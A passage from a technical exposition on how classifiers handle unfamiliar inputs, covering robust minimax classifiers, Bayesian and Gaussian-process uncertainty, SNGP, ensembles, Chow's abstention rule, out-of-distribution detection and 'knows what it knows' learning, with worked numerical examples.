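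In a two-dimensional illustration, Liu and Ziebart widened the generalisation distribution in steps from the source to the target. Target log loss fell, then rose when the distribution reached the target, because some labels were noise. The best distribution was in between, but they found it using target labels, which a user of the method doesn't have.

The same device can change the constant that predictions return to. Suppose the designer assumes that only the overall share of enlarged hearts carries over from adults to children. The statistic for the share then has a scaling factor of 1 everywhere, and the log-odds become a constant plus r(x) times the rest. Far from the adult data, the log-odds approach that constant. If the share were the only statistic, the constant would correspond to a prediction of 10%, the average label in the heart example. The same game therefore produces either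 the average-label fallback or the uniform prediction, depending on whether the designer believes that the source's label frequencies also describe the target.

### Later versions of the idea

Researchers have since used both the game and its scaling factor. Liu applied the classifier to active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples people should label. *Learning Calibrated Uncertainties for Domain Shift* (2020) starts from the same game, with the same constraint on source statistics, to get calibrated probabilities for unlabeled target data.

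*Density-Softmax* (2023) uses a similar formula, derived without an adversary. It multiplies a neural network's scores by the normalised likelihood of the input's internal features under a model of the training data. This factor lies between 0 and 1, and as it approaches 0, so do the scores, which makes the predictions approach uniform. A simple analogue for the running example multiplies the score, 1.5x, by the source density divided by its peak value. This gives class 1 a probability of 0.71 at x = 1, 0.60 at x = 2 and 0.51 at x = 3. Unlike the robust classifier, this version is never more confident than the original and requires no information about the target. But it is already underconfident at x = 1, where training data are plentiful. *Efficient Nearest Neighbor based Uncertainty Estimation for Natural Language Processing Tasks* (2024) describes the method's uncertainty estimates as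 competitive with the best available and its predictions as reasonably fast, though the method requires training a density estimator and training the base model several times.

Recent minimax methods often restrict the adversary in other ways. *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss* (2025) considers several labelled sources whose labelling rules differ. In one simulation, two sources had the same input distribution but different log-odds, and the target's inputs were centred elsewhere. Disagreement between real sources gives some evidence of how much labelling rules vary, which a single source cannot provide.

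In *Domain Adaptation with Target Information via Doubly-Anchored Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), the adversary for covariate shift changes which inputs occur but keeps the source's label probabilities. This favours classifiers that do well on inputs where the source loss is high. Liu and Ziebart contrasted their game with earlier methods of this type, which treated the target inputs as unknown. An adversary that can only change which inputs occur protects against an unexpected mix of patients, but the source data do not supply label probabilities for unfamiliar patients, so the method must get them elsewhere.

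## Uncertainty that grows with distance from the data

The robust classifier loses confidence in sparse regions because its log-odds contain a density ratio. A Bayesian classifier can lose confidence there without a density ratio and without any target inputs. Instead of choosing one set of parameters θ, it keeps a posterior, which is a probability distribution over all the possible parameters given the training data. The posterior combines how well each θ fits the labels with a prior, a distribution that the designer chose before seeing the data. The prediction for a new input is the average over the posterior:

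P̂(1|x) = ∫ P(1|x, θ) · P(θ|data) dθ.

Parameter values that give similar predictions near the training data can give different predictions far from it. In the running example, slopes of 1.2 and 1.8 give log-odds that differ by 0.6 at x = 1 and by 2.4 at x = 4.

### Averaging over slopes

For logistic regression the integral has no exact formula. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, use an approximation that they credit to Spiegelhalter and Lauritzen (1990) and MacKay (1992). If the log-odds at x have a normal posterior with mean m and variance s², the averaged prediction has log-odds of about

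m / √(1 + πs²/8).

The logistic curve is close to a rescaled normal cumulative distribution function, whose average over a normal distribution has an exact formula. The approximation replaces the logistic curve with that function, takes the average, and converts the result back to a logistic curve.

Suppose the slope in the running example has posterior mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.5, roughly what 40 training points would give.

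| x | Mean log-odds | Standard deviation | Single slope of 1.5 | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.989 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 0.9975 | 0.977 |
| 10 | 15 | 5 | 0.9999997 | 0.990 |

The mean and standard deviation of the log-odds both grow in proportion to x, so their ratio stays at 3. The log-odds of the averaged prediction therefore approach 3 · √(8/π), or 4.79, and the probability approaches 0.992. Averaging limits confidence, but the prediction never returns to one half. If both labels are equally likely at x = 4, the averaged prediction has an expected loss of 2.7 bits, compared with 4.3 for the single slope and 1 for a uniform prediction.

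The exact average has an even higher cap. Far to the right, every positive slope makes class 1 nearly certain and every negative slope makes class 0 nearly certain. Only uncertainty about the slope's sign still matters there, so the average approaches the posterior probability that the slope is positive, which is 0.9987 here.

More training data pushes the cap towards 1. With 1,000 points, the standard deviation of the slope is about 0.10, and the cap differs from 1 by less than one in ten billion. Nearly all of the extra points lie within 3 of zero, yet they make the classifier more certain at x = 10. That is reasonable if the log-odds are linear, but the posterior covers only uncertainty about the slope. More data from the same source reduces only the uncertainty that comes from limited data, which Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, separate from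 the uncertainty due to a model of the wrong form and the uncertainty due to a shift between training and use.

### The cap in ReLU networks

Kristiadi and colleagues proved that a similar cap holds for two-class ReLU networks, which otherwise become certain far from their data. They put a normal distribution on the weights, either in all layers or in the last layer only. For the last-layer version, the limiting log-odds are at most

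‖μ‖ / √(π/8 · λ_min),

where μ is the vector of mean weights and λ_min is the smallest variance of the weights in any direction. In the running example this gives 4.79 again. The bound can be very loose with many weights, because it depends on the direction that the data determine most precisely. If μ has length 1.5 and the smallest standard deviation is 0.01, the bound allows log-odds of 239.

The normal distribution came from a Laplace approximation, which takes the trained weights as the mean and derives the covariance from the curvature of the training loss. Where the loss is flat, many weights fit about equally well, so the variance is large. The method works on an already trained network. With two classes, the approximate average never changes which label is more probable.

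To test the cap, they trained networks on pairs of easily confused classes and scaled noise images by a factor of 100. The table gives average confidence, with the Laplace approximation applied to the last layer.

| Two classes from | Own test images, single network | Own test images, averaged | Scaled noise, single network | Scaled noise, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.9% | 79.4% | 100% | 67.5% |
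| CIFAR-10 | 96.3% | 76.4% | 98.9% | 50.6% |
| SVHN | 99.4% | 80.7% | 98.8% | 51.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.5% | 66.7% | 100% | 53.5% |

Averaging brought confidence on three of the noise sets close to 50%, but it also lowered confidence on familiar images by about 19 to 28 percentage points. Since the predicted labels stayed the same, the averaged classifier was underconfident wherever the original network's accuracy was well above the averaged confidence.

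The prior contributed heavily to both changes. Kristiadi and colleagues show that increasing its variance lowers confidence everywhere, and that setting it to zero recovers the single network. They chose the variance by rewarding high probabilities for the true labels of validation images and near-uniform predictions on noise images. The low confidence on scaled noise is therefore partly a result of this tuning.

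With ten or more classes, which the paper's theorem did not cover, the results varied. On noise multiplied by 2,000, last-layer averaging gave confidences of 17.4% for the CIFAR-10 network, 5.9% for CIFAR-100 and 99.9% for MNIST. Averaging over all layers with a richer covariance reduced the MNIST figure to 55.6% but raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 61.8%, where a uniform prediction would have 10% confidence.

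The cap disappears only if the variance of the log-odds grows faster than the square of the distance. With a variance of 0.25|x|³ in the running example, the probability of class 1 would be 0.90 at x = 4, 0.82 at x = 10 and 0.62 at x = 100, and would keep falling towards one half. Kristiadi and co-authors proposed a remedy for the cap in 2021. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues object in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2024) that this remedy addresses only inputs very far from the data, with nearby unfamiliar inputs an afterthought.

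### Weights that the data never tested

Averaging has a stronger effect in directions where the training inputs never varied. For example, suppose the earlier classifier, with log-odds 2.2 + 1.5s, also has a second feature t that was always zero in training. The data contain no information about the weight on t, so its posterior is the same as its prior. In this example, that prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the weight on s has a standard deviation of 0.5, as before.

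| Input (s, t) | Single set of weights | Averaged |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.994 | 0.988 |
| (8, 0) | 0.9999993 | 0.995 |
| (0, 8) | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| (2, 8) | 0.994 | 0.73 |
| (10, 800) | 0.99999997 | 0.51 |

At (0, 8), the single classifier returns the average label, 0.9, while the averaged one returns 0.61, which is much closer to uniform. But the 0.61 comes from the prior. With a prior standard deviation of 0.1 on the weight of t, it would be 0.88, and no amount of training data with t = 0 would favour one prior over the other.

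Whether this caution helps depends on what t is. Suppose t is a pixel that was black in every training image and is noisy in later ones, and that it has nothing to do with the label. At (2, 8) the single classifier has an expected loss of 0.05 bits and the averaged one 0.46, because the average includes many classifiers that react strongly to the noise. A penalty on the weights would have set the weight on t to zero, which is correct here. Izmailov and colleagues argued in 2021 that Bayesian averaging can do worse than a single fitted network under covariate shift, and an irrelevant feature like this is one way that can happen.

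### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, here over the log-odds as a function of x. The designer specifies it with a mean, usually zero, and a kernel k(x, x′), the covariance between the function's values at two inputs. With a local kernel such as

k(x, x′) = v · e^(−(x − x′)²/2ℓ²),

values at nearby inputs are strongly correlated and values at distant inputs are almost independent. The length scale ℓ sets how near is near.

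Suppose we know only that the log-odds at x = 2 are 3, which we learned from the training data. Let the prior standard deviation be 3 and let c be the correlation between the function's values at 2 and at a new input. The log-odds at the new input then have mean 3c and variance 9(1 − c²). Far from 2, c is close to zero, so the mean and variance return to their prior values of 0 and 9, and the prediction becomes uniform.

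The same observation leads to different predictions under other kernels. If k(x, x′) is proportional to x · x′, the Gaussian process is Bayesian logistic regression with no intercept, and the observation fixes the slope at 1.5. A third kernel, 9 · e^(−2 sin²(π(x − x′)/2)), makes the function repeat with period 2. The table gives the probability of class 1.

| Kernel | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 | x = 6 | x = 10 |
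|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.95 | 0.989 | 0.9975 | 0.9999 | 0.9999997 |
| Local, ℓ = 1 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Local, ℓ = 4 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Repeating | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

All four fit the data perfectly, so the differences at x = 4 come from the kernel. More source data would help choose among kernels that disagree close to the data, but with the same limits as in the earlier choice between a sine and a polynomial.

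The uniform prediction far from the data also depends on the prior mean being zero. For the heart classifier, a designer could set the prior mean to log-odds of −2.2, matching the 10% rate in adults. With a prior standard deviation of 3, the classifier would give a probability of 26% for a child whose image is far from all the adult images, because averaging over such a wide spread of log-odds pulls the probability towards one half.

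### SNGP

A Gaussian process with a local kernel on raw pixels usually classifies images poorly, so researchers often apply one to the internal features of a neural network. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, introduced a method of this type called SNGP, short for spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process. (The first author is Jeremiah Liu, not the Liu who developed the robust classifier.)

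They motivate it with a minimax argument like the one for the robust classifier, except that the source data fix the label probabilities completely inside a familiar domain and place no limit on them outside it. For log loss, and also for the Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities, the best prediction over K classes is

P̂(y|x) = P(y|x, familiar) · P(familiar) + (1/K) · P(unfamiliar).

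If the familiar prediction at x = 4 is 0.9975 and the input has a 30% chance of being familiar, the mixture gives 0.65. The proof assumes that the two domains do not overlap, so it covers only inputs that are definitely inside or definitely outside. It also doesn't show how to calculate the weight for an input in between, which is the hard part in practice.

Liu, Padhy and colleagues acknowledge in a longer study, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), that the uniform part is conservative. It assumes that the classes have nothing in common and that the truth is always as far as possible from the prediction. They agree that a non-uniform prediction is sensible when, for example, a classifier that has learned "truck" sees a pickup truck for the first time, because it has good reason to lean towards "truck".

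Liu and colleagues argue that estimating the weight requires "distance awareness", meaning that the classifier's uncertainty should rise with an input's average distance from the training data. Average distance is an odd choice. If half the training points are at −5 and half at 5, an input at 0 has an average distance of 5, but so does an input at 5, where half the data lies. The 2020 definition averages squared distances, which makes the empty middle closer to the data than either cluster. A Gaussian process with a short length scale does better than either definition because its variance is high in the gap.

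SNGP makes two changes to an ordinary network. The first replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process that has a local kernel. This layer passes the internal features h through 1,024 cosines with fixed random frequencies and shifts, then learns one weight per cosine for each class. A Laplace approximation gives the variance of the resulting scores, and the earlier formula, with its factor of π/8, uses this variance to shrink them. A prediction needs only one pass through the network.

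The second change keeps different inputs apart inside the network. In a residual network, each block adds a correction g(x) to its input x. If the correction changes by at most a fraction α of the change in x, the block multiplies the distance between two inputs by a factor between 1 − α and 1 + α. To keep α down, SNGP rescales any weight matrix that can stretch a vector by more than a set limit, a step called spectral normalization. The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With 12 blocks and α = 0.5, a distance can shrink about 4,000-fold or grow 130-fold. The guarantee also requires as many features as inputs, and Liu and colleagues accept that practical networks preserve distances only approximately.

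### What SNGP improved

Liu and colleagues trained a large residual network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on corrupted versions of the labeled test images. The table also gives the chance that a CIFAR-10 image receives a higher confidence than a house-number image from SVHN. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and log loss is in bits.

| Network | Calibration error, corrupted images | Log loss, corrupted images | CIFAR-10 ranked above SVHN |
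|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.153 | 1.50 | 0.946 |
| Spectral normalization only | 0.150 | 1.47 | 0.945 |
| Gaussian process layer only | 0.100 | 1.10 | 0.964 |
| SNGP | 0.099 | 1.07 | 0.960 |
| Ensemble of ordinary networks | 0.092 | 1.11 | 0.947 |
| Ensemble of SNGP networks | 0.042 | 0.85 | 0.967 |

On this task the output layer accounts for nearly all of SNGP's gain. Accuracy on the corrupted images hardly changed (79.0% for the ordinary network and 79.3% for SNGP), so the lower loss comes from more suitable confidence. These images are unfamiliar but still mostly recognisable, and a uniform prediction for all of them would have been much worse than the ordinary network's predictions. Its loss over ten classes is 3.32 bits, more than twice the ordinary network's.

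On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, SNGP reduced the calibration error on corrupted images from 0.103 to 0.045 and lost only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy on clean ones. Spectral normalization mattered more for text. One test trained a language model to sort requests into 150 services and measured whether it gave lower confidence to requests that belonged to none of them. Given a random request of each kind, the ordinary model ranked the two correctly 90% of the time. This rose to 94% with the Gaussian process layer alone and 97% with spectral normalization as well. On DNA from unknown bacteria, the score improved only from 64% to 67%, where guessing gives 50%.

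A Gaussian process layer does not guarantee a uniform prediction far from the training data. Kristiadi and colleagues combined one with their ReLU networks and measured an average confidence of 43% to 59% on noise multiplied by 2,000. They used a variational approximation, which summarises the training data by a small set of reference points. In a one-dimensional test by Liu and colleagues, an approximation of this type did not return to its prior mean away from the data. The cosine version did, though with some ripples because cosines repeat.

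### Which distance

A network trained to separate two classes can discard information that does not help separate them. An input unlike the training data may then have almost the same internal features as a training example, which researchers call feature collapse, and a Gaussian process layer will treat the unfamiliar input as familiar. Liu and colleagues saw this on two-dimensional data with two crescent-shaped classes. With the Gaussian process layer alone, uncertainty still depended largely on distance from the boundary between the classes. When they added spectral normalization, the uncertainty resembled that of an exact Gaussian process on the raw inputs.

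If the heart classifier's last features contained only the heart-to-chest ratio, for example, no output layer could distinguish a healthy toddler from an adult with an enlarged heart. Features that also preserve differences in body shape would put the toddler far from the adults.

Preserving every difference creates the opposite problem. A change in brightness moves an image far in pixel space without changing the diagnosis. Adding "not" to a sentence barely changes its text but can reverse its meaning. Liu and colleagues discuss both kinds of distortion, and argue that limiting how much distances shrink or stretch still helps preserve meaningful ones.

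People can also specify directly which changes matter. When Liu and colleagues trained the ordinary CIFAR-10 network on images altered in ways that leave the label unchanged, its accuracy on corrupted images rose from 79.0% to 87.5%, and its calibration error fell from 0.153 to 0.035, well below SNGP's 0.099. Adding SNGP lowered the error further, to 0.026. Liu and colleagues point out that the corrupted test images lie close to the altered training images. This remedy therefore depends on anticipating the shift.

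### An added class

Rashid and colleagues prevent high confidence far away by adding an extra class for unfamiliar inputs, in a method they call PreLoad, first released in 2023. The ordinary classes have scores that are linear in the network's last features G(x). The extra class has the score

w · G(x)² + b,

where the square applies to each feature separately and every weight in w is positive. A square eventually outgrows any linear function. For ReLU networks they prove that, along almost every ray away from the origin, the probability of the extra class tends to 1.

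In the running example, let the two original scores be 0.75x and −0.75x, so that their difference is the usual 1.5x, and let the extra score be 0.5x² − 5.

| x | Class 0 | Class 1 | Extra class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.499 | 0.499 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The constants 0.5 and −5 determine where the extra class takes over. In practice, training sets them using a separate collection of unfamiliar examples, so where the class takes over depends on which examples the designer collects. The growth argument also requires features that grow with distance from the data. It doesn't apply in directions the features ignore, where whether the extra class takes over depends on what the model learned from those examples.

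The extra class solves a slightly different problem from the one in the heart example, where a child's heart is either enlarged or normal and "unfamiliar" is not a third possibility. If a user drops the extra class and rescales the other two probabilities, the probability of class 1 at x = 4 returns to 0.9975, the same as under plain extrapolation. Splitting the extra class's probability evenly between the two labels gives 0.75, as in the SNGP mixture. Someone must therefore still decide how to divide that probability after the classifier detects an unfamiliar input.

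### Ensembles

An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained with different random starts or different samples of the data. It is a simple substitute for averaging over a posterior, but its predictions are uncertain far from the data only if its members disagree there. Ten logistic regressions with slopes between 1 and 2 all give class 1 a probability above 0.9999 at x = 10, so their average does too. Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern in two dimensions. Their ensemble of ten deep networks was uncertain near the boundary between the classes but confident about points far from both classes.

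Disagreement among an ensemble's models can also shrink as their errors grow. In *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025) used a dataset of 4,788 arrangements of carbon atoms, covering diamond, graphite and graphene, to train networks that predict an arrangement's energy and forces. These networks predict numbers rather than classes. They made ensembles of 100 models in each of four ways: resampling the data, starting from different random weights, switching off random units, and saving one network at different stages of training. When they tested the ensembles on crystal energies and vibrations outside the training data, the spread of the predictions often levelled off or even fell while the errors grew.

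One possible reason is that these networks use the hyperbolic tangent, which, like the sigmoid, makes outputs level off far from the data. The spread between networks then levels off too, however fast the true energy changes.

Kurniawan and colleagues also review earlier comparisons for such models. In one, no method was best in every setting, and in another, elaborate estimates of uncertainty did not consistently find difficult cases better than simple ensembles did. Haußmann and colleagues similarly write in their 2026 review that whether an estimate of uncertainty rises under a shift depends on the method, because most methods are calibrated only for data like the training data.

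## Abstaining, and telling unfamiliar inputs from ambiguous ones

When a classifier labels an X-ray, the hospital can accept the most probable label, which may be wrong, or pay a radiologist for a second opinion. How confident the classifier has to be before the hospital should accept its label depends on how much harm a wrong label would do and how much the radiologist charges.

### Chow's rule

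Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4 and abstaining earns nothing. If the most probable label has probability p, naming it earns on average

p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4.

This is positive only when p is above 0.8, so the best policy is to answer if the top probability exceeds 0.8 and to abstain otherwise. In general, if a right answer earns a, a wrong one loses b and abstaining loses c, the threshold is (b − c) / (a + b). If each abstention in the example lost 1 point, the threshold would fall to 0.6. This policy is called Chow's rule. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) traces research on selective classifiers, which may abstain, back to Chow's 1957 work on character recognition.

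If some errors are worse than others, each label has its own threshold. Suppose again that missing an enlarged heart has a loss of 9 and a false alarm has a loss of 1, and that asking a radiologist has a loss of 0.4. The classifier should then answer "normal" when the probability of an enlarged heart is below 4.4%, answer "enlarged" when it is above 60%, and ask the radiologist otherwise. It would ask about an unfamiliar child whether it predicted a uniform 50% or an average label of 10%. But if only 2% of the adult hearts were enlarged, a classifier that predicted the average label for unfamiliar children would answer "normal" for all of them.

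Chow's rule is optimal if the probabilities are right. In the running example, with rewards of 1 for a correct prediction, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, logistic regression abstains only on inputs within 0.92 of zero, which are 36% of target inputs. The table gives its average reward per target input under the three labelling rules from the minimax section, compared with 0 for always abstaining.

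| Policy | The line continues beyond 3 | Labels beyond 3 are coin tosses | The line reverses beyond 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, threshold 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.10 | −0.23 |
| The same, but always abstaining beyond 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Robust classifier, threshold 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

A confident extrapolator never abstains in the sparse region, so its reward there depends entirely on whether the line continues. The robust classifier abstains beyond about x = 2, which protects it, but it also abstains between 2 and 3, where answering would earn points. It loses more near zero, where it is overconfident. At x = 0.5, for example, it gives class 1 a probability just above 0.8 when the true probability is 0.68, so each answer there loses 0.6 points on average. The policy in the middle row does well in all three cases, but only because someone knew it should stop answering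 at 3.

### Predicting rewards instead of labels

A network can also learn to abstain without a threshold, by predicting the reward for each option and choosing the highest. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer −4 and abstaining 0, the expected reward for naming class k is 5P(k|x) − 4. A network that predicted these rewards accurately would make the same decisions as Chow's rule. Far from the training data, its predictions may be inaccurate, and the constant they tend to revert to affects its decisions.

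Kang and colleagues trained such a network on CIFAR-10. It had eleven outputs, one for the reward of naming each class and one for the reward of abstaining, and it learned by minimising squared error. A network that ignored the image would be right one time in ten, so the best constant prediction for each class is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5,

and for abstaining it is 0. When Kang and colleagues added more and more noise to photographs of cars, the predicted rewards moved towards these values and the network abstained more often. They compared it with an ordinary classifier that learned to choose the best action for each training image. Since the best action was always to name the correct class, this classifier never abstained, however noisy the images were.

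They repeated the comparison on three other datasets. OfficeHome shows everyday objects in different visual styles, while BREEDS living-17 and non-living-26 test a classifier on new subclasses of the classes it was trained on. The two networks earned similar rewards on images like those in training, but the reward predictor earned more than the other network as the shift grew.

Kang and colleagues also included an oracle, a classifier whose confidence they corrected by temperature scaling on labelled data from the shifted distribution before applying the optimal threshold. The reward predictor performed much more like the oracle than like the ordinary classifier, although it had no labels from the shifted distribution.

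The comparison leaves out an ordinary classifier with a threshold of 0.8 and no shifted labels. If it reverted completely to the average label over ten equally common classes, its top probability would be 0.1, so it would abstain too. The experiment therefore shows that a network's fallback can produce sensible abstentions, but not that predicting rewards is better than using a threshold. Kang and colleagues say that other methods of selective classification probably do better.

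The fallback also depends on the class frequencies. If 90% of the training labels belonged to one class, the average reward for naming that class would be 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, so the network would name it for every unfamiliar input. Raising the penalty for an error from 4 to 10 would reduce this average to −0.1, and the network would abstain instead, but it would also raise the confidence threshold for answering familiar inputs to 0.91.

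### Ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs

An input is ambiguous if its label would be uncertain even with unlimited data, and unfamiliar if it is unlike the training data. In the running example, x = 0 is ambiguous but familiar. The input x = 4 is unfamiliar, and its label may be almost certain or 50/50.

Chow's rule treats inputs with the same top probability alike, but the right response after abstaining may differ. Labelling more inputs near x = 4 would improve the classifier, while labelling more near zero would only confirm that the two classes are equally common there. Many researchers make a related distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) defines the first as uncertainty from limited, biased or incomplete training data, and the second as irreducible randomness.

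A classifier that averages over several models can tell unfamiliar inputs from ambiguous ones. The entropy of its averaged prediction equals the average entropy of the individual predictions plus a term for how much the models disagree. If two models both give class 1 a probability of 0.5, the averaged prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, and none of it comes from disagreement. If one gives 0.99 and the other 0.01, the averaged prediction is the same, but disagreement accounts for 0.92 bits of its entropy. This method identifies an unfamiliar input only if the models disagree about it.

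### Whether detectors answer the right question

Out-of-distribution detection means deciding whether an input came from a different distribution than the training data. Most detectors start from an ordinary trained classifier and flag inputs for which its confidence is low or its internal features are far from those of the training examples. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that no adjustment will make these methods reliable. Low confidence means that the classifier is unsure which of its known labels applies, and distant features mean that the input produced an unusual internal representation. An input from a different distribution may still get a confident prediction and have features close to those of the training examples.

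One reason is feature collapse, in which a network discards differences that do not help it separate its classes. A classifier for cars and trucks may label a picture of a dog as a truck with high confidence if something in the picture happens to match the features that distinguish trucks from cars.

Li and colleagues demonstrated this with a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10, which it classified with 95% accuracy. Its features for images of dogs overlapped almost completely with its features for cats. They scored each image by its Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far its features lie from the nearest class after allowing for their spread. This score had an AUC of 0.537 for telling dogs from the familiar classes, barely better than guessing.

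To see how much of the problem lies in the features, Li and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet and built an oracle for each one, a linear classifier trained to tell the features of ImageNet images from those of a particular unfamiliar collection. Although the oracle had labels that no real detector has in advance, it could not separate the two cleanly on the harder collections. Even for the largest network, which had learned from internet-scale data, the oracle's AUC was more than 5% below the maximum on one of them. A nonlinear detector could find differences that a linear one misses, so Li and colleagues go too far in calling this error irreducible for any method based on the features.

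Feature-based detectors also performed much worse than the oracle, mainly because they gave weight to irrelevant features. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions that best separated the familiar images from a given collection of unfamiliar ones, the AUC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions chosen for one collection made detection worse on others, so choosing them requires knowing what kind of unfamiliar input to expect.

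A classifier can have low confidence on familiar images and high confidence on unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so the label is uncertain even though the image is familiar. Confidence distinguished these photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUC of only about 0.6. Images of striped textures got the same range of confidence as ordinary ImageNet images. Across 14 networks, confidence thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

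Li and colleagues also tested adding a class for unfamiliar inputs. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network put bottles and cans in the "other" class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

Density alone cannot determine whether an input is familiar, although modelling the density of the training data looks like a more direct approach. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar inputs are normal with mean 0 and unfamiliar ones normal with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The familiar density is the same at −2 and 2. The unfamiliar density divided by the familiar one is e^(2x−2), which is 7.4 at 2 but only 0.0025 at −2, so an input at −2 is rare but almost certainly familiar.

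### What defenders of detection can reply

Detecting unfamiliar inputs often works despite these failures. Kang and colleagues cite findings by Hendrycks and others that networks tend to be less confident on such inputs, which makes confidence a surprisingly effective detector. Li and colleagues say that detectors can do reasonably well on benchmarks and that pretraining on many classes generally helps. Manchingal reports that a network detects unfamiliar inputs better than traditional approaches when it assigns degrees of belief to sets of classes, such as "cat or dog", as well as to single classes. But good average results on selected datasets don't rule out failures like the one with dogs and cats.

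Li and colleagues criticize Bayesian methods partly because uncertainty about a model's parameters vanishes with unlimited training data, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. In an experiment with three image classes, a Laplace approximation became worse at detecting unfamiliar images as the training set grew. This argument holds for a model whose parameters the source data can determine, such as the slope in the running example. But a Gaussian process with a short length scale stays uncertain at a distant input, however much data it has elsewhere, and the weight on a feature that never varied in training also stays uncertain.

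For abstention, the more important reply is that a user may not care where an input came from if the answer is right. Li and colleagues tested a language model on judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When thresholds on the usual confidence scores were set to accept 95% of familiar examples, they also accepted about 95% of examples from another dataset, SNLI. But SNLI has the same task and labels, so many of those confident answers may have been correct. Li and colleagues recommend choosing between detecting a shift and coping with it, and they note that training a network to be uncertain on outliers can reduce its accuracy under mild shifts. This reply does not help when a network is given a picture of a dog and none of its three classes is "dog", because every answer it can give is wrong.

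If unlabelled target inputs are available, a detector can also estimate the importance weight w(x), which directly addresses Li and colleagues' question. With equal numbers of source and target inputs, the probability that an input at x came from the target is w(x) / (1 + w(x)). In the running example, this is 0.33 at x = 0, 0.69 at x = 2 and 0.995 at x = 4. This probability doesn't show whether the extrapolated label at x = 4 is correct.

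### When two rules fit the same data

An input can be undetermined even if each of its features is familiar. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a story about a neural network that the US army supposedly built to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network worked suspiciously well because all the Soviet tanks had been photographed on a sunny day and all the American ones on a cloudy day, and it had learned to measure brightness. Taylor and colleagues call the story a "classic parable", and it should not be read as a documented event. They also pass on a similar recollection from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory had made microscope slides of different types of bugs on different days. A classifier told the types apart by the size of the bubbles in the slides.

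A picture of an American tank in sunshine combines a familiar tank with familiar light. The rules "go by the tank" and "go by the brightness" fit the training data equally well, but they classify the new picture differently.

Logistic regression may settle the matter by the scale of the features. Let t be 1 for an American tank and −1 for a Soviet one, and let brightness b be 3 in sunshine and −3 under cloud. Every training picture is then at (1, −3) or (−1, 3). Starting from zero, gradient descent makes the weights proportional to these numbers, for example

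log-odds of "American" = 0.5t − 1.5b.

This is 5 for the American training pictures and −5 for the Soviet ones. For an American tank in sunshine, at (1, 3), it is −4, so the classifier gives "Soviet" a probability of 98% and Chow's rule accepts the answer. A distance check wouldn't flag the picture either, because it is only 2 units from the Soviet training pictures, while the two groups of training pictures are more than 6 units apart.

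Taylor and colleagues suggest that a Bayesian classifier could recognise the ambiguity if it had a variable for how much the light matters. Whether it would do so in this example depends on the prior. Suppose the training data fix the log-odds of the training pictures at 5 and −5 but don't determine the individual weights. With independent normal priors of standard deviation 1 on the weights, averaging over the possible weights still gives "Soviet" a probability of 93%. With a standard deviation of 3, the probability is 75%, and Chow's rule abstains.

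Taylor and colleagues use the name inductive ambiguity identification for the problem of detecting such inputs and asking a person about them only when necessary. These inputs are not ambiguous in the sense used above, because one label for a sunny American tank would settle which of the two rules is right. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk from their research institute, MIRI, gives another example. A classifier trained only on house cats and dogs can't infer from that data whether a wild cat counts as a cat.

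### Learning with "I don't know"

In 2008, Li, Littman and Walsh formalized asking for help as "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning. The learner starts with a set of candidate rules, one of which is assumed to be true. Inputs arrive one at a time, in any order. For each input, the learner either gives a probability or answers "I don't know" and then sees a label. It fails if any probability it gives is off by more than a tolerance ε. The aim is never to fail and to say "I don't know" only a limited number of times.

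The learner keeps every rule that remains plausible and answers only when those rules' predictions agree to within ε. If the rules make definite predictions and the labels contain no noise, each "I don't know" eliminates at least one rule. The learner therefore abstains at most N − 1 times with N rules, or at most once with the two tank rules.

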